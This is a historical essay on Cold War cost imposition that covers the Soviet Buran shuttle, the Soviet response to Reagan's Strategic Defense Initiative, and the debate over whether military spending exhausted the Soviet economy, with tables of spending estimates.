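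Soviet commentators seem to have taken the programme more seriously than the Pentagon did. Andre counts scores of Soviet articles about it between the autumn of 1987 and the winter of 1988, many of them by Georgy Arbatov, the head of Moscow's main institute for the study of America, and reads them as signs of real concern. This evidence needs some caution because Andre was writing for the Competitive Strategies Office, and the programme's own managers had collected the Soviet quotations and circulated them in December 1988, when they badly needed proof of its value. Still, anyone in Moscow who relied on American announcements would have thought the programme far more purposeful than it was. Even Reagan's missile defence programme, which many later described as a great success for competitive strategies, had no explicit connection with the initiative.

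### Buran, a costly reply to nobody's plan

The Soviet Union also built a space shuttle, Buran, in response to an American programme that nobody had designed to lure the Soviets into competing. In the early 1970s NASA promised that a reusable shuttle would make spaceflight cheap if it flew often, and its plans assumed as many as sixty flights a year.

Soviet analysts did not believe the economic case for the shuttle. Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed the Soviet space industry's main research institute, later recalled their calculation. Each shuttle could carry almost 30 tonnes into orbit, so sixty flights a year would lift nearly 1,800 tonnes. The United States was then launching about 150 tonnes a year. The analysts could think of no civilian cargo that would account for the difference, and they could not see why the United States needed to bring large loads back from orbit.

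Soviet analysts concluded that the American space shuttle must have a military purpose. The US Air Force planned to launch shuttles from California as well as Florida, and the shuttle's wings were large enough for it to turn far off its orbital path as it came down. Some analysts feared that it could dip into the atmosphere over Moscow and drop a nuclear bomb. Others thought it would test laser weapons. In February 1976 the Soviet leadership approved a shuttle of similar size and capacity, so that the country could do whatever the Americans turned out to be planning.

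Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, and Russia cancelled it in 1993. The programme cost about 16 billion roubles, according to a widely quoted Russian estimate, but Soviet prices make that hard to convert meaningfully into dollars.

The analysts had been right about the economics. The American shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year and never became cheap. But they wrongly assumed that the Americans must have had a better reason than the one they gave. NASA had needed a large project to follow the moon landings, and it had used optimistic flight rates to sell this one. The military interest was real, since the Air Force had insisted on the big cargo bay and wings in return for its support, but there was no secret weapon.

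Much of this account comes from the later memories of people who worked on the Soviet programme, who may have made the decision sound more logical than it was. Soviet space engineers and the ministries behind them also stood to gain from a large new project. Even so, Buran shows that a government can see through a rival's public case for a programme and still overspend in response. Moscow would have saved that money if it had believed the shuttle was a hoax.

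Buran seems a poor example of successful American cost imposition, because the United States spent heavily on its own shuttle and did not set out to provoke the Soviet Union into copying it.

### What has to go right

Ekman thinks cost imposition can succeed only if planners correctly predict the rival's response and count both sides' costs honestly. Defence secretaries do not disclose their failures in reports to Congress, and Ekman warns that histories of the subject mostly record successes, often identified in hindsight.

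A wrong prediction about a rival can create danger as well as waste money. In the mid-1960s McNamara expected the Soviet Union to build defences against ballistic missiles, so he chose to arm each American missile with several warheads aimed at different targets. This was a sensible way to overwhelm a defence, but it also meant that one missile might destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave each side a reason to strike first in a crisis. Ekman writes that the problem took more than thirty years to remedy.

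He adds that the first state should consider whether its move might start a war, a danger he thinks is greatest early in an arms race. It should also consider whether the rival could respond with a technical breakthrough that leaves the first state behind. Finally, he says that any allies whose forces the plan depends on must be reliable, or the costs may fall back on the first state.

A treaty that caps each side's defence spending can help, because a rival that buys more air defence must then cut something else in its armed forces instead of taking the money from the civilian economy.

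Such a strategy also needs support for fifteen or twenty years, through several elections and changes of defence secretary, but the Competitive Strategies Council met for only sixteen months.

Predicting Soviet behaviour remained the hardest requirement, even for an office that Marshall's ideas had inspired. Its planners needed people who could think and decide as Soviet commanders would, and then follow what those commanders actually did. Andre reports that the Pentagon had trouble finding enough such people on its own staff, even after more than forty years of rivalry with Moscow. It relied on a contractor to organise a team to play the Soviet side in its war games.

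## The Soviet answer to Reagan's missile defence programme, 1983–1991

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by finding a way to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. The resulting research programme was named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called Star Wars. Its planners imagined several layers of defence, some in orbit. One would attack missiles while their engines were still burning, another would hit the warheads as they crossed space, and the last would stop the remaining warheads near their targets. The planners hoped to use lasers and particle beams as well as interceptor rockets.

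Almost none of this equipment existed. Yonas, a physicist, had led the planning group on beam weapons and became the programme's first chief scientist. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, he describes the original plan as five years of research costing $25 billion, after which the government would decide whether to build anything. Soviet leaders spent years trying to stop SDI even though, by Yonas's account, it had few if any technical achievements by 1986 that could have set off an arms race.

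### Public alarm and private calm

Moscow immediately accused the United States of trying to take away the Soviet ability to retaliate. The accusation made sense even if the defence would let some missiles through, because an American first strike could destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and a mediocre defence might then stop the few that Moscow could still fire. SDI also threatened the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which both countries had given up nationwide missile defences.

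Many Soviet officials thought SDI could also be used to attack. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, explains that they usually called its devices "space-strike weapons" because a laser strong enough to destroy a missile might also burn targets on the ground, with almost no warning. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, made this point in a letter to Reagan that June. American scientists who advised the State Department agreed in 1986 that such weapons were feasible, but thought nuclear missiles would be far more effective. A Soviet official who feared an attack from space had reason to oppose SDI even if he was sure it could never stop a missile.

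At first the alarm barely affected Soviet weapons planning. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet response from copies of government papers and personal notes kept by Vitalii Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw the arms industry, held about twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983, but Podvig could link none of the matters they dealt with to Reagan's announcement. In August Moscow proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing its anti-satellite system, but it had been seeking such a ban before Reagan spoke.

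Soviet industry did start or speed up work on some space weapons in 1984, mostly for reasons other than SDI. On 27 November the government approved Kontakt, a rocket that a fighter aircraft would fire at satellites. Two weeks earlier, the United States had tested a similar weapon that was not part of SDI. The Soviet government also overhauled Skif, a 1976 project to put a laser in orbit. Podvig thinks it did so mainly because the large rocket that would carry Skif was nearly ready, though Reagan's programme probably made it easier to lobby for such projects.

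### Scientists against design bureaus

Soon after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already learned how hard the problem was by working on Terra-3, a missile defence laser, during the 1970s. The government ended that project in 1978 because the laser could not stop a warhead.

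Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, also took part in a public study of SDI. Soviet scientists argued that the system would be extremely expensive and that Moscow could probably get round it with decoys, faster-burning rockets and other countermeasures. Sagdeev later said of the episode, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

The design bureaus that developed Soviet weapons had reason to want a more ambitious response, because they had long won funding by arguing that the Soviet Union must have whatever the United States had. M.I. Gerasev, a researcher at the Soviet institute for American studies, recalled "zealots" who welcomed SDI and came running with plans, "expecting to be showered with funds". The most eager were in the Ministry of General Machine Building, which made missiles and spacecraft. One of its bureaus had designed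 orbital battle stations.

Oleg Baklanov, who led the space industry, called SDI "a bluff and a myth" in a 1999 interview that Yonas quotes, and said that building it would have cost the Americans enormous sums for nothing. Yet in the 1980s he had championed the orbital laser. Baklanov gave the interview years after joining the failed 1991 coup against Gorbachev, so he may have exaggerated his earlier scepticism. If he did think SDI was a hoax at the time, the belief did not make him want to spend less, because he could still use the American programme to get money for his own.

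The scientists' doubts did little to restrain the industry. Their internal reports also called for more research on beam weapons, and Podvig suspects that this helped the bureaus make their case.

### The research packages of July 1985

On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the Soviet leadership approved two large packages of research and development. The first, D-20, covered ground-based missile defences, including a new system for Moscow and short-range interceptors to protect missile silos. The second, SK-1000, covered space-based and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own layered missile defence.

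SK-1000 was the closest Moscow came to matching SDI, but it did not commit the Soviet Union to deploying a national shield, and few of its projects were new. The missile defence system around Moscow dated from the 1970s. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet space project then under way, even the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle. Podvig thinks the industry grouped them to protect their funding.

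Some projects did speed up. The leaders ordered Skif's builders to launch a spacecraft in 1986, a year earlier than planned, although it would be a mock-up with little working equipment. A successful flight would have shown that Soviet industry could build large weapons in space and strengthened its case for more money.

In March 1986, according to Westwick, Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" He still thought the programme was dangerous, but he wanted to overcome what he called an obsession with it.

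A briefing paper from that autumn shows how uneven official opinion was. Holloway published it in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* with other documents from Kataev's collection. According to the paper, stopping every warhead was impossible in practice, and even in theory an American defence in 2010–2020 would stop only about 99 percent. Soviet long-range forces had roughly 10,000 warheads, so about a hundred could still get through if Moscow fired them all.

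But the authors also thought the Soviet Union was four or five years behind in research on space-based defences, partly because of poor computers, optics and sensors. They wanted the United States to stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten more years, in part "to gain time to conduct analogous work in our own country". Some Soviet officials were therefore still planning to match SDI, and hoped a treaty would help them catch up.

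### What Gorbachev said about exhaustion

Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. A few days before he left, he told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the main goal was to prevent a new stage in the arms race. "We will be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength," he said, according to notes by his foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, which Holloway quotes. He added that the Soviet Union would lose because the race was "already at the limit of our possibilities".

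He made a similar argument to the Politburo on 8 October, according to an extract from the German magazine Der Spiegel that National Review reprinted. He said the arms race was overloading the economy and warned, "If they force a second arms race on us, we will be finished."

At Reykjavik the two leaders came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev insisted that SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused. Explaining the failure to the Politburo on 14 October, Gorbachev said that the Americans had made a strategic error in believing that they "might exhaust us economically via arms race", according to the working notes (Politburo, 1986). He said they hoped to wreck the Soviet leadership's economic and social plans and so provoke popular discontent.

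This is a clear private statement of a trap belief, although Gorbachev thought the plan would fail. Later in the session, the head of the KGB mentioned Chinese comments on the military importance of space. Gorbachev replied, "They also would like to pull us into the competition with the SDI." "They" seems to mean the Chinese, and "also" suggests that he thought the Americans wanted the same.

Gorbachev's remarks before and after the summit can be reconciled. He could believe that a new arms race would ruin the Soviet Union, that the Americans wanted one for that reason, and that their plan would fail if Moscow declined to take part. But he also had reason to stress Soviet weakness before the summit, when he was asking the Politburo to accept concessions. Afterwards he had to explain why he had come home without an agreement, and he blamed American illusions.

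Although he suspected a trap, he opposed cutting defence spending. "We should not touch the allocations for defense," he told the same meeting, and he asked for special attention to a possible reply to SDI.

### A cheaper reply

That day the Politburo instructed the military and the defence industry to propose ways to defeat an American missile shield, particularly the part in space. By July 1987 they had put two programmes before the Defence Council, the senior body for military policy, and the government approved them soon afterwards.

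These programmes were an asymmetric response, since the Soviet Union only had to ensure that enough of its missiles got through. One programme, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), covered changes to missiles and warheads. Engineers could shorten the time a rocket's engines burned, when the rocket was easiest to see, and protect its body against lasers. They could also add decoys or make warheads manoeuvre. The other programme, Kontseptsiya-R, concentrated on ways to attack the satellites the shield would depend on.

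Podvig found Soviet estimates that compare the cost of Kontseptsiya-R with that of the 1985 packages.

| Programme | Approved | Main contents | Cost, if Kontseptsiya-R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Missile defences on the ground | About 20 |
| SK-1000 | July 1985 | Space weapons and most other space projects | More than 100 |
| Protivodeystviye | August 1987 | Missiles that could get through a defence | Not given |
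| Kontseptsiya-R | 1987 | Anti-satellite weapons, warning and tracking | 1 |

The table overstates the saving. SK-1000 included the Buran shuttle and Mir, which Moscow would have paid for anyway, and there is no comparable figure for the missile improvements. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are unreliable. Still, most of the new projects used proven technology, and none needed a breakthrough on the scale of an orbital laser.

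Moscow did not deploy any of the missile improvements in Protivodeystviye. They were meant for use if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union was also partway through replacing its missiles, so engineers planned to build the improvements into the next generation in the mid-1990s. SDI was far enough from deployment that they had time to wait.

If the United States had spent the planned $25 billion on SDI and the Soviet economy was half the size of America's, the programme would have burdened the Soviet economy more than the American one only if it caused more than $12.5 billion in extra Soviet spending. Nobody has a reliable figure for that extra spending, but Podvig's evidence suggests it was small, because the expensive projects had begun before SDI and most of the others never got beyond paper research.

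In a 1998 passage that Yonas quotes, M.A. Gareev, a former deputy head of the Soviet General Staff, wrote that the Soviet Union had surpassed the Americans in many areas of X-ray laser research but had spent "tens of times more resources". But he traced the Soviet work to the 1970s, so Reagan's programme cannot have caused all of that spending.

### Giving up the demand for limits

The countermeasures gave Soviet leaders a way to resolve a diplomatic problem. They had long argued that neither side could safely cut its missiles while the other was free to build a defence against them, so when arms talks resumed in 1985, they wanted limits on space weapons before reducing anything else.

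In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes a split over this policy when Gorbachev came to power. Some officials wanted to concentrate on long-range missiles and medium-range missiles in Europe, where they thought agreement was most likely. The General Staff and its allies in the Foreign Ministry put SDI first.

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve long-range nuclear forces and remove medium-range missiles from Europe, but only as a package with limits on SDI. At the Politburo meeting of 14 October, two members said they had considered a separate deal on the European missiles and decided against it. Yegor Ligachev feared that "Europe would slip away" if Moscow split the package.

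The policy changed within months. On 30 October the Politburo discussed letting the Americans test parts of SDI in the air and at ground test sites, though not in space, according to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006). In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped linking a deal on medium-range missiles to SDI, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty in Washington to eliminate those missiles. There Reagan said the United States intended to deploy SDI. Gorbachev replied, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

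The physicist Andrei Sakharov often gets credit for the change. Gorbachev released him from internal exile in December 1986, and two months later Sakharov told a Moscow forum that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts depend on SDI. Westwick calls this explanation "mythology", because Soviet opposition continued long after Sakharov spoke. In May 1988 Gorbachev was still warning Reagan about weapons that could strike the earth from space. The Soviet Union kept demanding limits on SDI in the separate talks on long-range missiles until 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the demand without the approval of the agencies that normally set arms control policy. The two countries signed a treaty to cut those missiles in July 1991.

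Skif shows how arms control began to override the weapons programme. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests, because they would have embarrassed a government campaigning against weapons in space. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. On 15 May the rocket worked, but a guidance fault sent the spacecraft into the Pacific. By September all work on its successor had stopped.

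### The interceptor test and the supposed sting

Some Americans later claimed that SDI had been bait. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called it "the greatest sting operation in history". Yonas, who helped to plan the programme, disagreed, saying "there was no sting, there was no plan".

The best-known evidence for deliberate deception concerns an Army test on 10 June 1984, when an interceptor hit a dummy warhead over the Pacific. In August 1993 the New York Times cited unnamed former officials who said the Army had rigged the test. They said the target carried a beacon to guide the interceptor, and that the wider deception helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars.

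In 1994 congressional auditors confirmed a different deception plan, for the first two tests in the series. The Army had intended to blow up the target if the interceptor passed close by, so that a near miss would look like a hit, but both interceptors missed by too much. The Army dropped the plan before the 1984 test, and the auditors judged that hit genuine, although the Army had warmed the target and turned it side-on to make it easier for the interceptor's heat sensor to detect.

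The plan is also poor evidence that SDI was a trap. The first test took place on 7 February 1983, six weeks before Reagan's speech, so the Army could not have devised the trick to support his programme.

There is little sign that the deception influenced Moscow. Podvig links the Soviet decisions of 1984 to other causes, such as the American anti-satellite tests. In a 1986 briefing paper, Soviet analysts did judge that the Americans were close to completing heat-seeking guidance for interceptors, which Soviet engineers lacked. If the 1984 test contributed to that judgement, the analysts were responding to technology that had really worked.

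### What held Moscow back

The Soviet Union refused to race in missile defence but kept improving its missiles. It built no nationwide shield and let its space laser programmes lapse. Explaining this restraint means explaining why Soviet leaders approved a large research package in July 1985 and had turned away from much of it by 1987.

The explanation that Soviet leaders feared a trap fits part of the record. Gorbachev told the Politburo that America wanted to exhaust the Soviet Union, and the Politburo asked for countermeasures the same day. But engineers had started some of the countermeasure projects in 1984 or earlier, and Podvig reports no case in which officials cancelled a weapon because they thought the Americans wanted them to build it. Gorbachev's suspicion may have made the cheaper course more attractive, but he would have had reason to choose it anyway.

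Doubts about the technology cannot explain the timing on their own either, because Velikhov's group had expressed them before the leaders approved the 1985 packages. By 1987, however, the military and the industry had a detailed plan for defeating SDI, based on several years of study. Soviet leaders could now believe that the shield would fail even if the Americans built much of it. This kind of hoax belief was more useful than a prediction that American engineers would get stuck, because Moscow could act on it without relying on their failure for its security.

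Soviet specialists had also grown less optimistic about missile defence in general. When the military worked out how well a Soviet system would have to perform, the requirements turned out to be technically unrealistic.

The evidence on money is harder to interpret. Podvig found that the efficiency of military programmes and the transfer of resources to civilian use became prominent in the Kataev papers only around 1988, after the key decisions on SDI. Yet Gorbachev had told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country was at its limit. Kataev worked in the defence industry department, whose officials had little reason to bring up cuts, so his papers may understate how much the expense worried Gorbachev. That worry helps to explain why he wanted arms control so badly, which in turn led projects such as Skif to lose political support. But it is not evidence that the Soviet Union lacked the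 money for the research it had already approved.

Confidence in the countermeasures and progress in the arms talks therefore explain the timing best. Economic strain made Gorbachev more eager to take the opportunity. He did suspect a trap, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on that suspicion.

### Larger claims for SDI

Other writers have given the programme much more credit. The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote in 1992 that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge" by promoting reform inside the Soviet Union. According to an American assessment in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV*, stopping SDI was one of Gorbachev's two main aims in arms control. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology.

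Shultz's recollection is hard to reconcile with the Soviet briefing paper, in which full-scale deployment of space-based defences was not expected until after 2010. Podvig also disputes that stopping SDI was Moscow's main goal. He argues that Soviet negotiators would have changed their positions on other weapons to get limits on SDI if those limits had mattered most, but they hardly did so. He thinks they saw SDI as an obstacle to the missile cuts they wanted.

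Yonas long felt that SDI had played some part in ending the Cold War, but his final view is close to Podvig's. He concludes that the Cold War was already ending on its own and that SDI stood in the way of an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. He also accepts Podvig's argument that Gorbachev feared his own arms industry. His theory about Reykjavik is that Gorbachev insisted on the word "laboratory" to stop the coming launch of Skif, which might have started a race in space.

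The theory is plausible but depends on guesses about Gorbachev's state of mind. Yonas also places the launch shortly after the summit, but it took place seven months later. By then officials had removed the most provocative experiments. Gorbachev allowed the launch to go ahead, which would be a strange decision if he had given up a historic agreement to prevent it.

In an earlier draft of his study, Podvig (2013) quoted the historian Raymond Garthoff's verdict that SDI "never got off the ground" as economic pressure. SDI also failed in another of its aims, persuading Moscow that large missiles were no longer worth buying. Soviet engineers responded by looking for missiles that could get through the defences. One design bureau that had no long-range missile under development proposed a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid them, and won approval in February 1987. The Soviet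 Union tested the glider twice in 1990, and Russia kept the project after the Soviet Union broke up.

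## The dispute over whether the arms race exhausted the Soviet Union

SDI was a small part of a much larger American build-up. *John Lewis Gaddis on Reagan and Gorbachev* reports that the Pentagon's budget almost doubled between 1980 and 1985, though inflation accounts for some of the rise. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, many people in Washington, and later in Moscow and Beijing, concluded that it had ruined itself trying to keep up.

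The boldest version of this view is that American pressure bankrupted the Soviet Union. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* describes this as the American right's explanation, which credits Reagan's weapons and tough talk. Peter Schweizer set it out at length in *Victory* (1994), which the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Who Won the Cold War* (1996) reviewed alongside other books. In his account, the Reagan administration secretly planned to strain the Soviet economy by forcing Moscow to compete with new American weapons, cutting off Western technology, and encouraging Saudi Arabia to pump more oil, which would lower the price of the main Soviet export. In his subtitle, though, Schweizer claims only that the plan "hastened" the collapse.

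A more modest view is that military spending weighed heavily on the Soviet economy, whoever was responsible for it, and left Gorbachev with fewer choices. Sceptics instead blame the failures of central planning, the fall in oil prices, Gorbachev's own reforms and the nationalism of the Soviet republics. Some doubt that the country was doomed. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Soviet Might-Have-Been* describes the historian Stephen Cohen's 2004 argument that further reforms could have saved the Soviet system.

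People who argue about whether the arms race exhausted the Soviet Union often have different events in mind. Gorbachev began his deepest military cuts in December 1988, the economy began to collapse in 1990, and the state broke up in 1991. Heavy military spending could have led to the cuts without causing the break-up.

### Counting Soviet military spending

Throughout the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet government said it spent 17 to 18 billion roubles a year on defence. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls this "a transparent lie". Two former Soviet defence officials, Yuri Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, later explained that the government had left weapons purchases and military research out of the defence budget and recorded them as spending on the civilian economy.

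The CIA ignored the official Soviet figure for military spending and made its own estimate. Its analysts estimated how many tanks, missiles and soldiers the Soviet Union had, priced each in dollars, and added them up. They then converted the total into roubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them and estimated exchange ratios where they did not.

Estimates of Soviet military spending depended heavily on the prices used. Suppose an army has 100 soldiers and 10 tanks. At home a conscript costs 1 and a tank costs 20, so the army costs 300. At the prices of a country that pays its soldiers much more, a soldier costs 20 and a tank 40, so the same army costs 2,400. Soldiers account for a third of the first total and five-sixths of the second. The dollar figure gives some idea of how large the Soviet forces were by American standards, but it does not show what the Soviet economy gave up to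 pay for them.

Rouble prices were misleading too, because the state subsidised its arms factories and their suppliers. In 1988 the armed forces paid 34.2 billion roubles for weapons. Dmitri Steinberg, an economist who questioned officials in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, found that subsidies had added another 44.7 billion roubles, bringing the total cost to more than twice what the military paid.

In the 1970s Western intelligence learned of a Soviet figure for military spending in 1970 of 50 billion roubles, more than double the CIA's estimate. The agency raised its estimate, although it insisted that its own work on prices would have led it to do so anyway. The revision meant that the Soviet economy was working much harder than the CIA had thought to produce the weapons it had, not that there were twice as many weapons.

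William Lee, a former CIA employee who became one of the agency's fiercest critics, started from Soviet statistics instead. He took the total output of the machine-building industry, subtracted what civilian users seemed to have received, and treated the rest as weapons. Small mistakes in this calculation can produce large errors in the result. If total output is 100 and civilian use is 80, weapons account for 20. An analyst who overestimates civilian use by 5 percent will put it at 84 and underestimate weapons by a fifth. Soviet officials had foreseen this kind of analysis, and Harrison cites a 1937 document in which they worried that published industrial figures might reveal arms purchases.

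Harrison compared the main estimates for 1980, including one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Defence burden |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 49 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget, on the fuller basis adopted in 1989 | 49 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
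| US Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |

One document suggests a still higher figure. In 1991 or 1992 someone sent the economist Peter Wiles a photocopy of a secret report dated January 1981 and signed by B.V. Konoplev, a Communist Party official. It put Soviet military spending in 1980 at 166 billion roubles. After removing pensions, construction and rent for foreign bases, Harrison calculated a burden between 22 and 25 percent, which he thought might be unprecedented for a great power in peacetime. But nobody knows where the photocopy came from, and some of its numbers look too neat. For instance, upkeep of the armed forces is exactly 40 percent of the total. Harrison gave the document 21 marks out of 40 for authenticity, about what he would expect by chance.

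Estimates for the later 1980s vary almost as widely. Foyen's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending* (1988) described a SIPRI study that put Soviet military spending at five to seven times the official figure. Steinberg's final estimate for 1987 and 1988 was 20 to 21 percent of output, but he included foreign aid and preparations for wartime mobilisation, which most countries leave out of their military spending figures.

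Soviet leaders disagreed about the military burden as well. Gorbachev later wrote that it was 20 percent of output, and his conservative colleague Ligachev put it at 18 percent of national income. Baklanov, who spoke for the arms industry, said it was below 12 percent but later conceded that it might have been 15 percent. Until 1988 the government treated the totals as a state secret. Authorised officials passed them from hand to hand, and some members of the Politburo were not allowed to see them.

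The Soviet defence burden was heavy on any credible estimate. The United States spent about 5 percent of its output on defence in 1980, and even the lowest Soviet figure in the table, excluding the false official one, is one and a half times that share.

### Whether the burden rose after 1983

The record gives little support to the claim that Reagan's build-up drew the Soviet Union into overspending. If it had, Soviet military spending should have risen faster after the build-up began. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) reports that Brezhnev and his two elderly successors capped the growth of Soviet military spending. In October 1982, when the American build-up was well under way, Brezhnev lectured his commanders on keeping costs under control.

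Gorbachev removed the cap and put an increase in military spending into the five-year plan for 1986–90. Masliukov and Glubokov say that real spending peaked in 1988–89. Spending growth therefore did pick up after 1983, but mainly under Gorbachev, whom Reagan is said to have frightened into retreat.

Gorbachev may have been responding partly to American weapons, as he was with some of the missile defence research he approved in 1985. But Brooks and Wohlforth offer another explanation for the wider increase in military spending. In their account, Gorbachev expected faster economic growth to pay for it, and he thought the arms industry, the most advanced part of Soviet manufacturing, could help modernise the rest.

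The increase was also fairly small. On the accounting basis the government adopted in 1989, the Soviet defence burden rose from 7.9 percent of output in 1980 to 8.6 percent in 1989. The American burden rose too, from about 5 percent in 1980 to about 6 percent in 1986. Even if Reagan caused all of the Soviet increase, the American burden grew by at least as much.

These Soviet figures leave out the hidden subsidies, so they may miss part of the growth. CIA estimates also show the burden rising in the early and mid-1980s. But a country's defence burden can rise without a change in its military plans. Suppose the burden is 15 percent and military spending grows by 2 percent a year. The burden stays the same if the economy also grows by 2 percent, but reaches about 16.6 percent after five years if the economy stops growing. Soviet economic growth was slowing, for reasons that had little to do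 with Reagan.

Supporters of the bankruptcy theory could reply that Moscow would have cut its forces in the early 1980s if Washington had not been building up its own, so even level Soviet spending would count as a response. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, gave this argument some support. He recalled that Reagan's hard line strengthened the officials who wanted "a mirror-image of Reagan's own policy", as History News Network reports. But he was arguing that Reagan's policy had backfired. To show that it also cost Moscow a great deal of money, historians would need evidence of planned cuts that Soviet leaders dropped because of the American build-up.

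Most of the burden long predated Reagan's presidency. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* explained in 1988 that Brezhnev had given the military "carte blanche for a massive buildup" when he came to power in 1964. The reasons included American forces, Soviet quarrels with China and the generals' political influence. The buildup cannot have been a response to weapons that Reagan ordered seventeen years later.

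### Could military spending have caused the collapse?

Harrison uses a simple model, based on work by the economist Murray Wolfson, to explain how an arms race might destroy an economy. In this model, a government needs enough investment to replace worn-out machinery, enough consumption to keep the population loyal and working, and enough military force to deter an attack.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and needs 30 for investment, 50 for consumption and 15 for defence, leaving the government 5 to spare. Its rival then builds up its forces, and the cost of deterrence rises from 15 to 25. The three needs now total 105, which is 5 more than the country produces. If the government cuts investment, output will fall and the shortfall will grow. If it cuts consumption, people may stop working or rebel. A rival whose economy is growing faster can keep raising the cost of deterrence until the economy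 or the government fails.

Harrison gives reasons to doubt that the model fits the Soviet Union, although it seems to. Real economies seldom have such sharp limits. Despite heavy bombing, Germany tripled its war production between 1941 and 1944 and built new factories faster than the Allies destroyed them. Gorbachev also took an option that the model does not allow for. He decided that the country needed less military force than his predecessors had thought, and cut defence to make room for the other two needs, but the economy still collapsed. If military spending had been the main cause, the cuts should have brought some relief.

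Economists who compare countries have not found that peacetime military spending reliably slows growth. Harrison explains why it might not. If the money comes out of consumption, people are permanently poorer than they would have been, but their living standards can keep rising at the same rate. If it comes out of investment, growth slows for a time and then recovers. He adds that the Soviet economy may have been less flexible than a market economy, so a steady military burden could have become harder to bear over time. He writes, "We suppose it must have mattered but we are still not sure how."

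The Soviet budget deficit grew much faster than the defence burden. It rose from 2.4 percent of output in 1986 to 11 percent in 1989, according to figures that Brooks and Wohlforth collected. In the government's revised accounts, the defence burden rose by less than one percentage point over the whole decade.

Other causes match the timing of the Soviet economic crisis better than the arms race does. The price of oil roughly halved in 1986. Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cost the state a large part of its tax revenue, and his reforms let factories raise wages while the shops had no more goods to sell than before.

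Schweizer's defenders can credit Reagan with the fall in oil prices, but Saudi Arabia had its own reason to pump more, since it had lost much of its market by holding back production. Even if Washington did arrange the fall, this was not baiting, because it reduced Moscow's income without luring Moscow into spending anything.

### Decline or new ideas

The American political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth make the most careful case that economic pressure ended the Cold War. They try to explain why Gorbachev gave up the old Soviet foreign policy, not why the Soviet Union broke up.

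Their argument starts with Soviet economic growth, which had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Before the First World War, Britain had lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year, and the British elite had been deeply alarmed. The Soviet Union was also trying to overtake a richer country, so falling further behind was a serious setback.

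The Soviet Union's other commitments were becoming more expensive too. It sold oil and raw materials to its allies in Eastern Europe and got shoddy goods in return. Foreign aid took another 2 percent of output. Western companies were sharing the cost of new technology across borders, without Soviet participation. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8 million. Soviet commanders feared that the next generation of weapons would depend on electronics that their own industry could not supply.

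Brooks and Wohlforth then look at how officials with different beliefs responded. If the "new thinking" of Gorbachev's reformers was decisive, conservatives who rejected it should have had a different plan. Instead, many accepted that the old policy was unaffordable. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, later said, "We had to find an alternative to the arms race." Igor Belousov, who oversaw the arms industry, told colleagues that the country needed a treaty on long-range missiles "like we need bread and water". Such men had good reason to claim afterwards that the Soviet Union could have carried on and that Gorbachev had betrayed it.

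Gorbachev began by raising military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan. He turned to large unilateral cuts only in 1988, after his attempt to speed up the economy had failed. Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the new ideas were largely a product of Soviet decline rather than a separate cause of the change in policy.

Robert English, a specialist on Soviet reformers, disagreed. According to a 2001 review in *America* of his book *Russia and the Idea of the West*, he traced the new thinking to research institutes founded in the 1950s and 1960s, long before the economic crisis. He thought the Soviet Union was in no danger of immediate collapse in 1985, and that another leader might have reacted quite differently.

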